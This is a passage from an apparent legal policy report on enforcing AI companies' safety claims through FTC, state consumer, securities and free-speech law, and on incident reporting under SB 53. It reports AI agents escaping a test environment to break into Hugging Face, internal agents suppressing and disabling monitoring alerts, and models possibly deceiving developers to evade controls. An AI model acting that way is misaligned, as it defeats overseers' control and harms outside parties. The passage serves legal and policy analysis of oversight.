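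The third condition, materiality, is the hardest to meet for claims about catastrophic risk. A business choosing a coding assistant may not care whether the same model could help someone build a weapon, since most of the harm would fall on other people. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that a company wouldn't make them otherwise, but the company can try to prove that customers ignored them.

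### Vague boasts

The FTC generally ignores puffery, meaning exaggerations that ordinary people don't take seriously, and courts reject most lawsuits over it. Grossman's "best ulcer doctor in the world" is a typical example.

Much of what AI companies say about safety comes close to puffery. The examples below are from two state lawsuits against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the first three, and the last is from the California Attorney General's summary of OpenAI's assurances.

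| Claim by OpenAI or its chief executive | Could a court test it? |
|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Hardly, since it describes an attitude |
| ChatGPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Only in part, because customers expect some exaggeration in a slogan |
| On realistic data science tasks, ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" | Yes, by examining or repeating the comparison |
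| OpenAI tests its models in environments secure enough to contain them | Yes, from the company's records and from what the models did |

Context can turn a boast into a factual claim. "Our model is safe" means little by itself, but next to a list of completed tests it suggests that the model passed them. The rule on puffery still favors companies that avoid specifics, because a company that promises to "take safety seriously" is much harder to sue than one that promises a particular test. Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks gives them the same reason to be vague.

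### Precedents from privacy policies

The FTC has long treated a company's published privacy policy as a promise to its customers. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, promised in its policy not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent. It rented the information to marketers anyway, and later rewrote the policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC charged that breaking the promise was deceptive, and that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting the information.

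A safety framework is similar to a privacy policy, because the company writes it voluntarily and publishes it partly to win trust. The first half of the Gateway case would apply fairly directly to an AI company that secretly skipped a promised safeguard. The second half is less useful, because Gateway's change harmed customers who had given it information under the old promise and could no longer take it back. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, customers could read the announcement and leave. Consumer law is therefore much more useful against secretly broken promises than against openly withdrawn ones.

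The sums can also be much larger than $4,608, though usually not for a first violation. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of repeatedly breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook paid no fine but accepted an order to stop. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so an AI company's first broken promise might lead only to an order placing it under supervision. But that order would make the promise legally binding, with heavy penalties for breaking it again.

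### The FTC investigates Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to an unnamed source cited in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said they concerned possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency had started the investigation that summer.

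The FTC needs the marketing materials so it can compare them with the internal records. An incident might prove deception if it contradicts what the company was telling customers at the time, but not merely because it was dangerous.

Later in October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC is using its investigative powers, and the demands do not accuse either company of breaking the law.

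An agency with this much discretion can also change direction. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order it had obtained a year earlier against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Less than a year later it was investigating two of the largest AI companies. A company deciding whether to keep an expensive promise cannot easily predict how the FTC would respond if it broke that promise.

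### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had found that OpenAI's escaped agents accessed five customer datasets. The Attorney General's complaint names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the business it oversees. The complaint relies on two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend it to. Public nuisance law lets the state ask a court to stop conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community.

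In its deception claim, the state alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to prevent a breakout. According to the complaint, OpenAI instead removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment and broke its own internal policies.

The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of the escape, which leaves open how much the company knew. If it missed the signs, it may have honestly believed its assurances, but honest belief would not be a complete defense under a law that doesn't require intent. OpenAI has said that it discovered the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. That makes deliberate deception less likely, but it also suggests that OpenAI did not provide the constant oversight it had allegedly promised.

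California alleges that the attack was part of a pattern. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that most of the cases the company had identified were of low severity and had little or no impact.

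The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It served a subpoena on September 30, and says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. But OpenAI told the BBC that it had been transparent and responsive to the attorney general's office, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

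Pusateri also said that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI company had identified. The BBC noted that Anthropic, Google and Meta had reported similar attacks by their own models. Pusateri's argument is a weak answer to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public, though it may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue. It could also help the state argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

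OpenAI has better arguments. It could argue that its assurances described general practices and did not guarantee that no model would ever escape. It could also argue that few people chose ChatGPT because of how securely OpenAI tested its unreleased models. The state may answer the second argument by saying that it is protecting the public as well as OpenAI's customers, and that anyone with a computer connected to the internet had an interest in the truth.

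The nuisance claim avoids these arguments because it doesn't depend on any statement, but it stretches existing law further. Nuisance law developed to address problems such as blocked roads and polluted air. California courts have applied it to companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend the state's nuisance law to the marketing of opioid painkillers, reasoning that this would make the law a way to regulate almost any product. A California judge could be persuaded by either example, and would also have to decide whether one break-in and a risk of future ones interfere with a public right.

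Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other companies may conclude that they should publish less. But the gap between 80 incidents and 27 also hurts OpenAI, so the suit gives companies that do publish a reason to make their disclosures complete.

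### Why California used older laws

The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, and neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions a claim under it. Likely reasons include the act's high threshold of harm and its weak coverage of testing. To prove that OpenAI had broken its framework, the state would also have had to find a clear enough promise in it, which could have led to another dispute like the one over the "Critical" threshold. The act's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk was a more plausible basis for a claim, but OpenAI could have tried to show that its assurances were honest and reasonable.

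The older laws also offer more remedies. SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines, while under the older laws California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The state is also seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If it counted one violation by each of the two defendants for each of 80 incidents, they would owe $400,000 in total. If it instead counted one by each defendant for each of a million misled Californians, they would owe $5 billion.

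California could still use SB 53 indirectly, through the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices. The case is at an early stage, and as of November 17, Bot Mutiny had found no report of a ruling or a formal court response from OpenAI.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida had sued first, on June 1, 2026, and its case is mainly about ChatGPT's effects on users. It names chief executive Sam Altman and several OpenAI companies as defendants. According to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, the ten counts include four under the state's consumer protection law, as well as negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

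Florida's test for deception closely resembles the FTC's. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, "to the consumer's detriment". Florida's complaint alleges that OpenAI falsely told the public that ChatGPT was safe, told parents that it was suitable for teenagers, and claimed to have tested its safety adequately while undermining safety for profit. It also alleges that advertisements showed ChatGPT running a farm and giving health advice without disclosing that its answers could be wrong. According to Florida, the consequences included ChatGPT encouraging suicide and helping mass shooters.

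Florida's allegations are easier to connect to consumers than California's. A parent who let a child use ChatGPT because of a safety advertisement would be a standard example of consumer reliance. But whether testing was "adequate" is partly a matter of opinion, and OpenAI will probably describe some of its slogans as puffery. Florida's strongest evidence would be an internal record showing that OpenAI skipped a specific test it publicly claimed to have done, or knew of a specific danger it denied.

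Florida is asking for damages, an end to the alleged deception, and up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Under the state's definition, a violation can be willful even if the company didn't know its conduct was deceptive but should have.

In September, Florida also asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. If the court agreed, a consumer protection case would impose something close to licensing on one company. That would be a very large remedy for misleading advertisements, and a judge could more easily order OpenAI to correct the advertisements or restrict minors' access.

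The case has moved slowly. It went to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In mid-November, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the suit and the request for an injunction as under deliberation.

Other states have followed Florida. Boone reported that at least eight were already suing OpenAI over harm to children and adults when California filed its case. In reply to those suits, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

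### OpenAI's agreement with California

A state can also make a safety promise binding by putting it in a contract. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, so OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, needed to satisfy him before it could finish restructuring as a more conventional business in October 2025. He dropped his opposition in return for a signed agreement. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, describes the agreement as binding and says it included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Under the terms announced at the time, the committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

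This arrangement avoids two problems with voluntary frameworks. OpenAI cannot normally change a contract without the other side's consent, so it can't escape the promise by publishing a new version. The state can also enforce the promise without showing that anyone believed or relied on it. If the agreement requires the committee to review every model, failing to review one is a breach.

But a contract can be enforced only on its terms, and a committee that reviewed the experimental models and wrongly judged the testing environment secure would have done what the agreement required. This may be one reason the title page of California's complaint lists nuisance and unfair competition but not breach of contract, even though the attorney general who brought the suit had signed the agreement.

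Outsiders can't enforce the agreement either. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, asked the attorney general to investigate alleged conflicts of interest at OpenAI and confirm that its new structure provided strong enough oversight, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026).

California also had unusual bargaining power. Anthropic and Google have no large charity to restructure, so the attorney general has no similar approval to offer them. Governments could seek such terms when they buy AI services or support data centers, but a company could turn down the deal if it thought the terms were too strict.

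### Misleading investors

Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares and other investments. Its main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements of material fact and omissions that make a company's statements misleading. The rule also covers private companies. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused the private blood-testing company Theranos of raising more than $700 million through false claims about its technology. An AI company that gave investors fabricated test results could face the same kind of case, even before it sold shares to the public.

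Fraud under Rule 10b-5 is harder to prove than deception under consumer law. The SEC must show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it, although negligence is enough in some cases over share sales. Investors who sue under the rule must also prove that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. A company is not liable under the rule for complete silence, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2024 case against the infrastructure company Macquarie.

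Safety claims can matter to investors. Massey Energy, an American coal company, had told shareholders that safety was a priority and published favorable accident figures. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people, and Massey's share price fell. Shareholders sued, a judge allowed their case to proceed, and the company that had since bought Massey agreed to pay $265 million. On their own, Massey's general statements about safety might have been puffery, but its accident figures could be checked.

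For an uncertain event, courts judge materiality by weighing its probability against its likely effect on the company. This test leaves out much of the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Florida's complaint puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion. Suppose a company worth $850 billion had a 1% chance of causing an accident that did $2 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss would be $20 billion, but the shareholders' would be at most $8.5 billion, because they can lose no more than the value of their shares. Securities law counts only the shareholders' expected loss, which would be smaller still if the victims were unlikely to win compensation.

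### Forecasts and share offerings

AI companies often make forecasts about future models, and securities law protects many forecasts by companies that already file public reports. Under a 1995 statute, investors generally can't hold such a company liable for a forecast if it came with meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if they fail to prove that the company knew it was false. This protection applies to private lawsuits but not to cases brought by the SEC.

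The 1995 statute's protection for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. Congress left them out partly because a new company has no public record against which investors can compare its predictions. A company in an IPO can still rely on an older, less generous rule developed by courts, under which sufficiently specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading.

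If an AI company goes public and its offering document contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission, investors who bought the shares can generally sue without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Opinions get more protection than statements of fact, but the Supreme Court held in a 2015 case against the pharmacy company Omnicare that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

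Suppose, in a case modeled on OpenAI's incidents, that an AI company wrote in its offering document that it believed its testing environments were secure, and described 27 escapes when it knew of more than 80. Investors could argue that the omitted incidents undermined the stated opinion. The company would answer that they were too minor to matter, and the court would need details of each one. California says OpenAI refused to provide such details about its own incidents.

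In May 2026, the Sacramento Bee reported that a jury's rejection of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission had made it easier for OpenAI to go public. It also reported that SpaceX, which had acquired xAI earlier that year, was expected to go public soon.

An IPO would force a company to describe its main risks in a document that lawyers, bankers and auditors had examined. It would also create a large group of shareholders who could sue, and lawyers willing to represent them. Companies usually list every danger they can think of in very general terms, which protects them from lawsuits but tells readers little. In 2021, however, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing a privacy failure as a possibility after it had already discovered one. By the same reasoning, a company whose models had repeatedly escaped would risk liability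 if it warned only that they "may" escape.

### How the older laws compare with SB 53

| Route | Who has to be misled | What the enforcer must prove | When it can act | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Consumers | A material claim likely to mislead them; no intent | After the claim; a fine usually requires a second breach | Any claim that affects customers |
| State consumer law | Consumers, or in California the public | Likely deception; Florida's penalties also require that the company should have known | After the claim; penalties possible in a first case | Any subject and any size of harm |
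| Securities law | Investors | A material falsehood, usually with intent or recklessness; less after a public offering | Usually after investors have lost money | Anything important to the value of an investment |
| OpenAI's agreement | Nobody | A breach of its terms | As soon as the state learns of a breach | OpenAI only |
| SB 53's ban | Nobody in particular | A materially false or misleading statement, subject to the good-faith exception | After the statement, with no need for harm | Catastrophic risk and framework compliance |

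The choice of law matters most when a company speaks to officials. Suppose an executive falsely tells a state legislator in a private meeting that the company's model gives no help with biological weapons. Consumer law and securities law fit poorly because the legislator isn't buying anything. SB 53's ban applies to the statement itself, and the state can argue that the statement was material because it could have affected a vote.

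Consumer law works better when the subject is ordinary, such as a chatbot's safety for teenagers, or when the damage is limited, as it was at Hugging Face.

No route on its own is quick enough to stop a dangerous release unless a judge grants an emergency order. California sued about four months after the break-in, which is fast for a case this complicated, but Florida had been waiting more than five months for a ruling when Digital Policy Alert listed its case in November. SB 53 would not necessarily be faster, since the attorney general must still investigate and go to court, but it requires the company to publish a framework and test summaries in advance. Investigators then have specific statements to check, whereas under consumer law alone the state must begin with whatever the company chose to say.

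The older laws also leave more for a judge to decide. No court has settled whether an assurance about testing unreleased models is material to someone who uses ChatGPT, or whether an AI company's experiments can be a public nuisance. If California wins on either point, its consumer law will cover much of the conduct that SB 53 misses. If it loses on both, OpenAI's critics will have a stronger case for a statute that directly addresses conduct during training and testing, as OpenAI itself requested in August.

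## Free speech limits on these rules

SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework, including information they might prefer to keep private, and penalizes them for some false statements. The First Amendment protects both the right to speak and the right not to, as Congressional Digest's *Regulating Commercial Speech* (2026) explains, so a company could challenge either rule. Courts would apply a different test to each. The disclosure rule is most likely to survive a challenge when it covers facts about a product, and the ban on false statements when the company is trying to sell a product.

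### The tests for compelled speech

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Commercial speech, roughly speech connected with selling goods or services, gets less protection. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe two tests for commercial speech that are easier for the state to meet. Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980), requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The more lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985).

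Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. Ohio required him to disclose that they could still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement, reasoning that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about its own service. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require a commercial disclosure that is purely factual and uncontroversial if it is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

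The Court read that test more narrowly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had ordered licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not cover the notice, because it described the state's services instead of the centers' own and because abortion is a controversial topic. The Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings. Even so, Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have since blocked cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger.

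*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement. It suggested that a state could require a platform to publish its existing policies, but not to give its views on politically charged subjects the state had picked.

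### A required framework and a required statement of danger

Most of SB 53's framework duty looks like the part of the *X Corp.* law that the court was willing to accept. A company describes its own procedures in its own words, and many customers want to know how a supplier tests its models. A challenger could argue that California chose the ten subjects, and that one of them, models getting around human oversight, is a danger some people consider imaginary. But a company that holds this view can say so in its framework. The duty to follow the framework mostly regulates conduct, so it is easier to defend than the duty to publish.

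A law that required each company to publish how dangerous it believes its models are would be much more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. Suppose a state demanded a company's estimate of the probability that its next model will contribute to 50 deaths. The company's belief is in a sense a fact, but a recent ruling on climate disclosures suggests that this would not be enough for a court to uphold the law.

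On November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided Ninth Circuit panel allowed California to make large companies report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It found that the state probably could not require them to report emissions elsewhere in their supply chains or the financial risks they face from climate change. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court as comparing a company's own emissions figures to "product warnings in capital markets" and as saying that the climate-risk reports called for "subjective ideological assessments". According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected to making companies predict uncertain things such as future legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage.

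An AI company could make the same objection to publishing a probability of catastrophe. The state would answer that the climate law required companies to report what the outside world might do to them, whereas this rule would require them to report what their products might do to other people, which is closer to an ordinary safety warning. That difference is real, but the Ninth Circuit has also blocked a California law that made online businesses report the risks their products posed to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the court did not consider those reports commercial speech because the law required businesses "to opine on" the risk of harmful content.

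SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, which mixes facts with judgment. The tests a company ran and the model's scores are facts about a product. The company's conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable is a judgment on a disputed subject, so it is the part a court is most likely to strike down.

### xAI's suit over training data

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is testing whether a state can require even plain facts. California's AB 2013 makes developers publish a high-level summary of the data used to train a generative AI system. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts twelve required topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information and when the company collected it. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. It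 argued that the law compelled it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people compare models. xAI had argued that the state's real aim was to root out certain kinds of bias, but Bernal noted that the wording it relied on came from a supporter's testimony and did not appear in the statute. He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has mostly confined *Zauderer* to misleading advertising. xAI had not produced enough evidence to win at that stage, but MLex (2026) quotes Bernal as finding "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

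The choice of test is now one of the main issues on appeal. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California, points out that the Ninth Circuit held in 2019 that *Zauderer* also applies to disclosures unrelated to deception. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) argues that courts should limit *Zauderer* to preventing deception, because the government's long-standing interest in fighting fraud was the reason for relaxing the usual rule.

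The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That is a hard question for California because it defends the law by saying consumers would find the information useful. Popular AI found no decision as of November 28. AB 2013 remains in force, and the district court has paused its own proceedings.

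Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts, although the advocates it interviewed thought xAI would probably lose. A defeat for California would hurt SB 53 more than a victory would help it. A state that can't make a company name the sources of its data will struggle to make the company summarize its risk assessments. Even if California wins, a court might still find that the assessments contain too much opinion for a state to require the summaries.

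The Supreme Court may also change the tests. In *PhRMA v. O'Day*, drug companies are challenging an Oregon law that makes them explain price increases. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in 2025, and xAI filed a brief supporting their request for review. On June 22, 2026, the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views. *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge* (Morgan, 2026), which opposes the Oregon law, cites an estimate that the Court eventually takes 70 to 75% of cases where it asks for the government's views. If the drug companies win, SB 53's requirement to publish a justification for changing a framework could be vulnerable, because it also makes a company explain a business decision.

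### When the law can punish a falsehood

A ban on false statements raises a different problem, because the Constitution protects many lies. Xavier Alvarez, an elected member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the federal law that made such lies a crime. Four of the six justices in the majority wrote that a statement does not lose protection just because it is false. They distinguished laws against fraud, defamation and perjury, where the lie causes a recognized harm or corrupts an official process. The other two thought a narrower law might be valid.

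*Central Hudson* allows a state to ban misleading commercial speech outright, because commercial speech is protected in order to give buyers useful information. In an earlier case, the Court also reasoned that sellers can easily check facts about their own products, and that the profit motive will keep them advertising even if the law punishes mistakes. But the profit motive may not keep AI companies talking about catastrophic risk, because they can often stay silent about it without losing sales.

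SB 53's ban applies whether or not the company is selling anything. If a court decided that a particular statement was not commercial, it would be reviewing a law that singles out one subject (catastrophic risk) and one group of speakers. The Ninth Circuit is suspicious of such laws. In October 2026, Tallman (2026) applied strict scrutiny in *CA Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* to a California law that protected employees who skipped meetings about their employer's political or religious opinions, partly because the law depended on the meeting's topic.

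### Nike's defense of its factories

The closest precedent for an AI company's essays and interviews is *Kasky v. Nike*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2002. After critics accused Nike of using Asian factories that mistreated workers, the company defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It claimed, among other things, that the factories obeyed local wage laws. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate.

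The court ruled for Kasky by four votes to three. It considered whether the speaker was a business, whether the intended audience included customers or people likely to influence them, such as reporters, and whether the message made factual claims about the speaker's own products or operations in order to promote sales. Nike's statements met all three conditions, so they were commercial speech even though they dealt with a matter of public concern. The court did not decide whether they were false. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without a ruling, and Nike settled. California's courts must still follow *Kasky*, but federal courts can decide differently under the First Amendment.

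Suppose the chief executive of an AI company publishes an essay containing these four claims:

- "AI could cause a catastrophe within ten years."
- "Congress should not license AI models."
- "Outside experts tested every model we sell before its release."
- "I think our next model is very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon."

The first two statements are opinions on public questions, and the state can't punish them even if they prove badly wrong. The third is a checkable claim about the company's products. Under *Kasky* it is probably commercial speech if the company expects customers to read the essay, and placing it among political arguments doesn't protect it. The fourth is harder to classify because it concerns the company's own product but is a forecast, and the executive may be writing mainly to influence legislators. Evidence that the company used the essay to reassure customers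 would help the state's case.

*Kasky* should help California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on the same unfair competition law. OpenAI's alleged assurances about secure testing resemble Nike's statements about its factories, since both describe business practices that customers can't see.

### Four kinds of statement

| Statement | Likely protection | Falsehoods a state could most safely punish |
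|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | None if it is misleading | Material misstatements, including careless ones |
| System card | Little for product facts; more for general discussion of AI | Careless or deliberate misstatements about tests and safeguards |
| Chief executive's essay | Full for opinions on public questions; less for facts about the company's own products | In California, product claims aimed at customers; otherwise, deliberate deception that causes a recognized harm |
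| Testimony to a legislature | Strong, because it is political speech and a form of petitioning the government | Deliberate lies about facts, especially under oath |

A system card describes a particular product, and customers use it when choosing a model, although it is not a typical advertisement. A large developer can also use it as the transparency report that SB 53 requires, and a state that can validly require a report can punish false statements in it. Even if a court struck down the reporting requirement, a company would have no right to deceive its customers in a system card it chose to publish.

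Testimony fits *Kasky* poorly because legislators aren't there as customers. The state can still punish perjury, and California already forbids lobbyists from trying to deceive legislators about material facts. SB 53's ban also covers sincere but careless statements, such as an executive mistakenly assuring a committee that a model posed no danger. The ban is probably hardest to defend here. A penalty for careless testimony would also give an attorney general a way to punish companies for opposing a bill.

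### Writing a rule that survives

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to tie disclosures to a product and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A law could therefore require a company to list the tests of whether its model can help with biological weapons, who ran them and what they found, without requiring it to say whether the model is "safe". The company should be free to add its own explanation.

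Lawmakers could require a company to assess danger and send its conclusions to an agency confidentially. This avoids forcing the company to announce an opinion to the public, but it doesn't remove the constitutional problem. The Ninth Circuit blocked the law about risks to children even though that law kept the reports confidential.

Legislators also need evidence to defend these rules. In the climate case, the court credited studies showing that companies cut their own emissions by about 7 to 8% when they had to report them. But it rejected California's argument that the law would prevent deception, because the state had not shown that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people. AI legislators should put specific examples of misleading safety claims on the record before they vote. They should also write each part of a law so that it can operate alone. The district court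 in the climate case must now decide whether the emissions reporting that the appeals court allowed can survive without the part it rejected.

Lawmakers could make the degree of fault required under the false-statement ban depend on the setting. Careless falsehoods could remain punishable in advertisements, system cards and other statements aimed at customers, while the state would have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth in essays and testimony. New York's original rule would also have been easier to defend in court than the present ban, but a rule with two levels of fault would still cover interviews.

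The European Union has more room to regulate. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression, including that of companies, but allows restrictions that are proportionate to a legitimate aim. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ban on certain promotional claims on tobacco packaging, even when the claims were true. The Code of Practice's forecasts of when models will reach a higher risk tier are the kind of prediction that troubled the Ninth Circuit, but if such forecasts were mandatory, the argument in an EU court would mainly be about whether the burden was proportionate to the danger.

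## Finding out what happens inside a company

To prove that a company skipped a promised test or misstated a result, an official needs records that usually exist only inside the company. No agency routinely inspects those records under SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The act does require companies to send the state some information, including reports of serious incidents.

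### Incident reports

A frontier developer of any size must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York allows 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's signing memo, under which the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred.

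Both deadlines favor companies that monitor their models badly, because a company that notices an incident late can report it late. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the July 2026 break-in and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. In New York, a company could also spend weeks investigating before it "determines" that an incident occurred.

The definition of an incident is a bigger obstacle. California, New York and Illinois all use the same one, which covers four events:

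- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke that behavior.

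If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the company would not have to report the theft under this definition until somebody got hurt.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so only the item on deception could have applied. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, worked through its conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or just used every available means to finish their task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not deception, so the exception for tests probably didn't apply. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk, because the financial damage was limited. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The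 public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators instead.

Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a developer to send a report only if a model deceived it, but officials often need the report to work out whether that happened. They would require reports of unexpected behavior, security failures and signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, even when nobody was harmed. An agency could then adjust the list as it learned which events mattered.

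A broader definition could produce many more reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that Anthropic has disclosed four cases of its models getting into outsiders' systems during testing, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. It also cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behavior. At an hour per report, 20,000 reports would occupy about ten officials for a year. Companies could report the most serious events immediately and summarize the others periodically, which is close to what Arnold and Llerena suggest.

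The reports contain very little. A company must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and must say whether the event involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same four things, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Under these rules, a report on the Hugging Face attack could have left out how secure the testing environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape and whether anything similar had happened before.

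LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws also don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the company must keep. A company that routinely deletes records of its agents' actions could file an accurate report that nobody can check.

OpenAI also disclosed the attack to the European Union's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A specialist regulator may therefore hear about events that fall outside the American definition, although the disclosure alone doesn't show that European law required OpenAI to report the attack.

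### Summaries of risk from internal use

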